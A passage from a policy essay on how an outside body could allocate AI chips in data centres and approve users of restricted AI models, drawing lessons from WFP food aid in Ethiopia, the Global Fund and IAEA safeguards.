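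| Funding independent of the host | Moderate | A fee paid into a fund the host doesn't control |
| An appeal route | Plausible | A separate panel with a deadline |
| A credible threat to stop | Strong | Power to close one account and to withhold deliveries |

The recipient list seems to matter most. Before 2023, WFP had only totals, so it had nothing to compare with what happened at a distribution point. With its own register, it could look for duplicates, missing people and repeated collections.

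In a data centre, the outside body could issue each tenant a digitally signed permission stating the number of chips and the dates. The software that assigns work to chips would accept only jobs with a valid permission. The host runs that software and could bypass it, so the body would still need to compare permissions with use. If it had approved 6.48 million chip-hours in a month, equal to 9,000 chips running continuously, and independent meters recorded 6.9 million, it would know that about 580 chips' worth of work had no approved user. It would also have to check who was behind each approved tenant.

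Publishing the list of recipients could help expose fake ones. In an Ethiopian village, neighbours can recognise an invented household on such a list. Rival companies might similarly recognise a front company on a list of tenants, although many tenants would object to being named. The body could name only tenants above a certain size.

The evidence that access helps is less direct. USAID found the diversion in Tigray within weeks of resuming regular field visits, which shows the value of visiting in person. It's unclear from the sources whether those visits were unannounced, but a host that knows the date can stage a great deal, as North Korea did. A body that allocates a data centre's chips would have a practical reason to keep staff there permanently. Local officials couldn't easily prepare for an inspector who is there every day, though they might befriend or threaten one.

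Supply is harder to control for chips than for food, because a delivered chip keeps working. The outside body could own the chips, as the IAEA owns the uranium, but a host government could still seize them. Delivering the chips in batches would limit the loss. If a data centre due to receive 10,000 H100s got them in four equal batches, each after a satisfactory inspection, a host that cheated after the first batch would have only 2,500. Those would still supply 40 million TPP, more than three times the threshold in the November rule.

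The body's income must not depend on pleasing the host, for the same reason that an auditor's shouldn't depend on pleasing its client. The income should also be secure for several years, as WFP's shortfall shows. A data centre could afford to provide this more easily than a relief operation can. Twenty staff at $200,000 each would cost $4 million a year, or 0.8 per cent of the price of 10,000 chips at $50,000 each.

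Appeals protect people from the outside body's mistakes. Ethiopian officials told WFP's auditors that they worried the new method might exclude people who needed food. Complaints and other messages recorded by WFP in the country doubled to 46,009 in 2024, which could mean that there were more problems or that more people knew how to report them. For a data centre, appeals should go to a panel independent of both the host and the outside body. The restricting authority should have to give the panel reasons for a refusal, in confidence if they rest on intelligence.

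The threat to stop food aid to Ethiopia was credible because USAID and WFP carried it out. They suspended aid almost simultaneously, which left the government with no other supplier of that size. The suspension did great harm. CNBC Africa's *UN food agency failed to act as U.S. aid was looted* reports that a Catholic bishop in Tigray called it a disaster and said people were dying. A threat to stop chip deliveries would put less pressure on the operator if it could turn to Chinese suppliers instead.

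The Global Fund's experience suggests that the host also needs a clear way to regain control. The African Constituency Bureau's *Enhancing the Global Fund’s Additional Safeguard Policy*, a response from African countries that receive the Fund's grants, argues that a country without exit criteria has no incentive to work towards leaving the policy. An agreement with a data centre could state, for instance, that the operator would take over admissions after three years in which independent checks found no unapproved users. Inspections would have to continue afterwards, because the operator could otherwise comply for three years and then admit unapproved users.

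### What delegation costs

Hosts object to losing control even when they accept the reason for it. The African Constituency Bureau appreciates that the Global Fund's policy kept health services running, but complains of higher costs and reduced national control. It says the Fund's managers sometimes bypassed national committees until a major problem arose. But some staff of national health programmes told the inspector general that the policy protected them from biased selection.

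A government that has courted investment in data centres would probably object more strongly to a foreign body deciding which of its companies may use them. One compromise would be to divide the capacity, as EuroHPC does, and let the host favour its own universities and companies in its half. But half of a 10,000-chip data centre is about 80 million TPP, nearly seven times the November threshold, and a barred tenant would naturally end up in the host's half. That half would therefore need audits at least as strict as before.

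Handing distribution to an outside body also slows it down. The Global Fund's financial controls made payments take longer to approve, and long consultations and official clearances were among the reasons WFP's registration fell behind in Ethiopia's Somali region. Cloud customers used to renting chips within minutes would not wait for a committee to approve each rental. The body could approve regular customers in advance and let small rentals start immediately, as long as it totaled rentals by ultimate parent company to catch a large customer splitting its use into small rentals.

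The outside body can itself become careless or corrupt. In June 2023, WFP expanded its work with three NGOs in Tigray without first assessing their capacity, even though it had noted that one of them had been involved in manipulating distribution lists. In some of WFP's local offices, monitors reported to the managers whose programmes they monitored, and staff told the auditors that this sometimes made it hard to raise problems. An organisation that earns fees for managing a grant or a data centre may also be slow to conclude that the host is ready to take over.

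For chips, tenants might bribe the body's staff for scarce capacity, the host government might threaten its local employees, and the US government might use the body to favour American companies. The body should therefore publish its criteria and submit a random sample of its decisions for review by a second organisation that it neither chooses nor pays. The staff who approve tenants should not also inspect how those tenants use the chips.

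For restricted AI models, an outside body could approve users and issue their logins while the developer ran the servers. The Commerce Department's short-lived list for Mythos 5 was only a partial version of this, because Anthropic still controlled the accounts. A permanent body would need staff who understand cybersecurity well enough to judge applications quickly. If it took weeks to approve a hospital under attack, the restriction could do more harm than the misuse it was meant to prevent.
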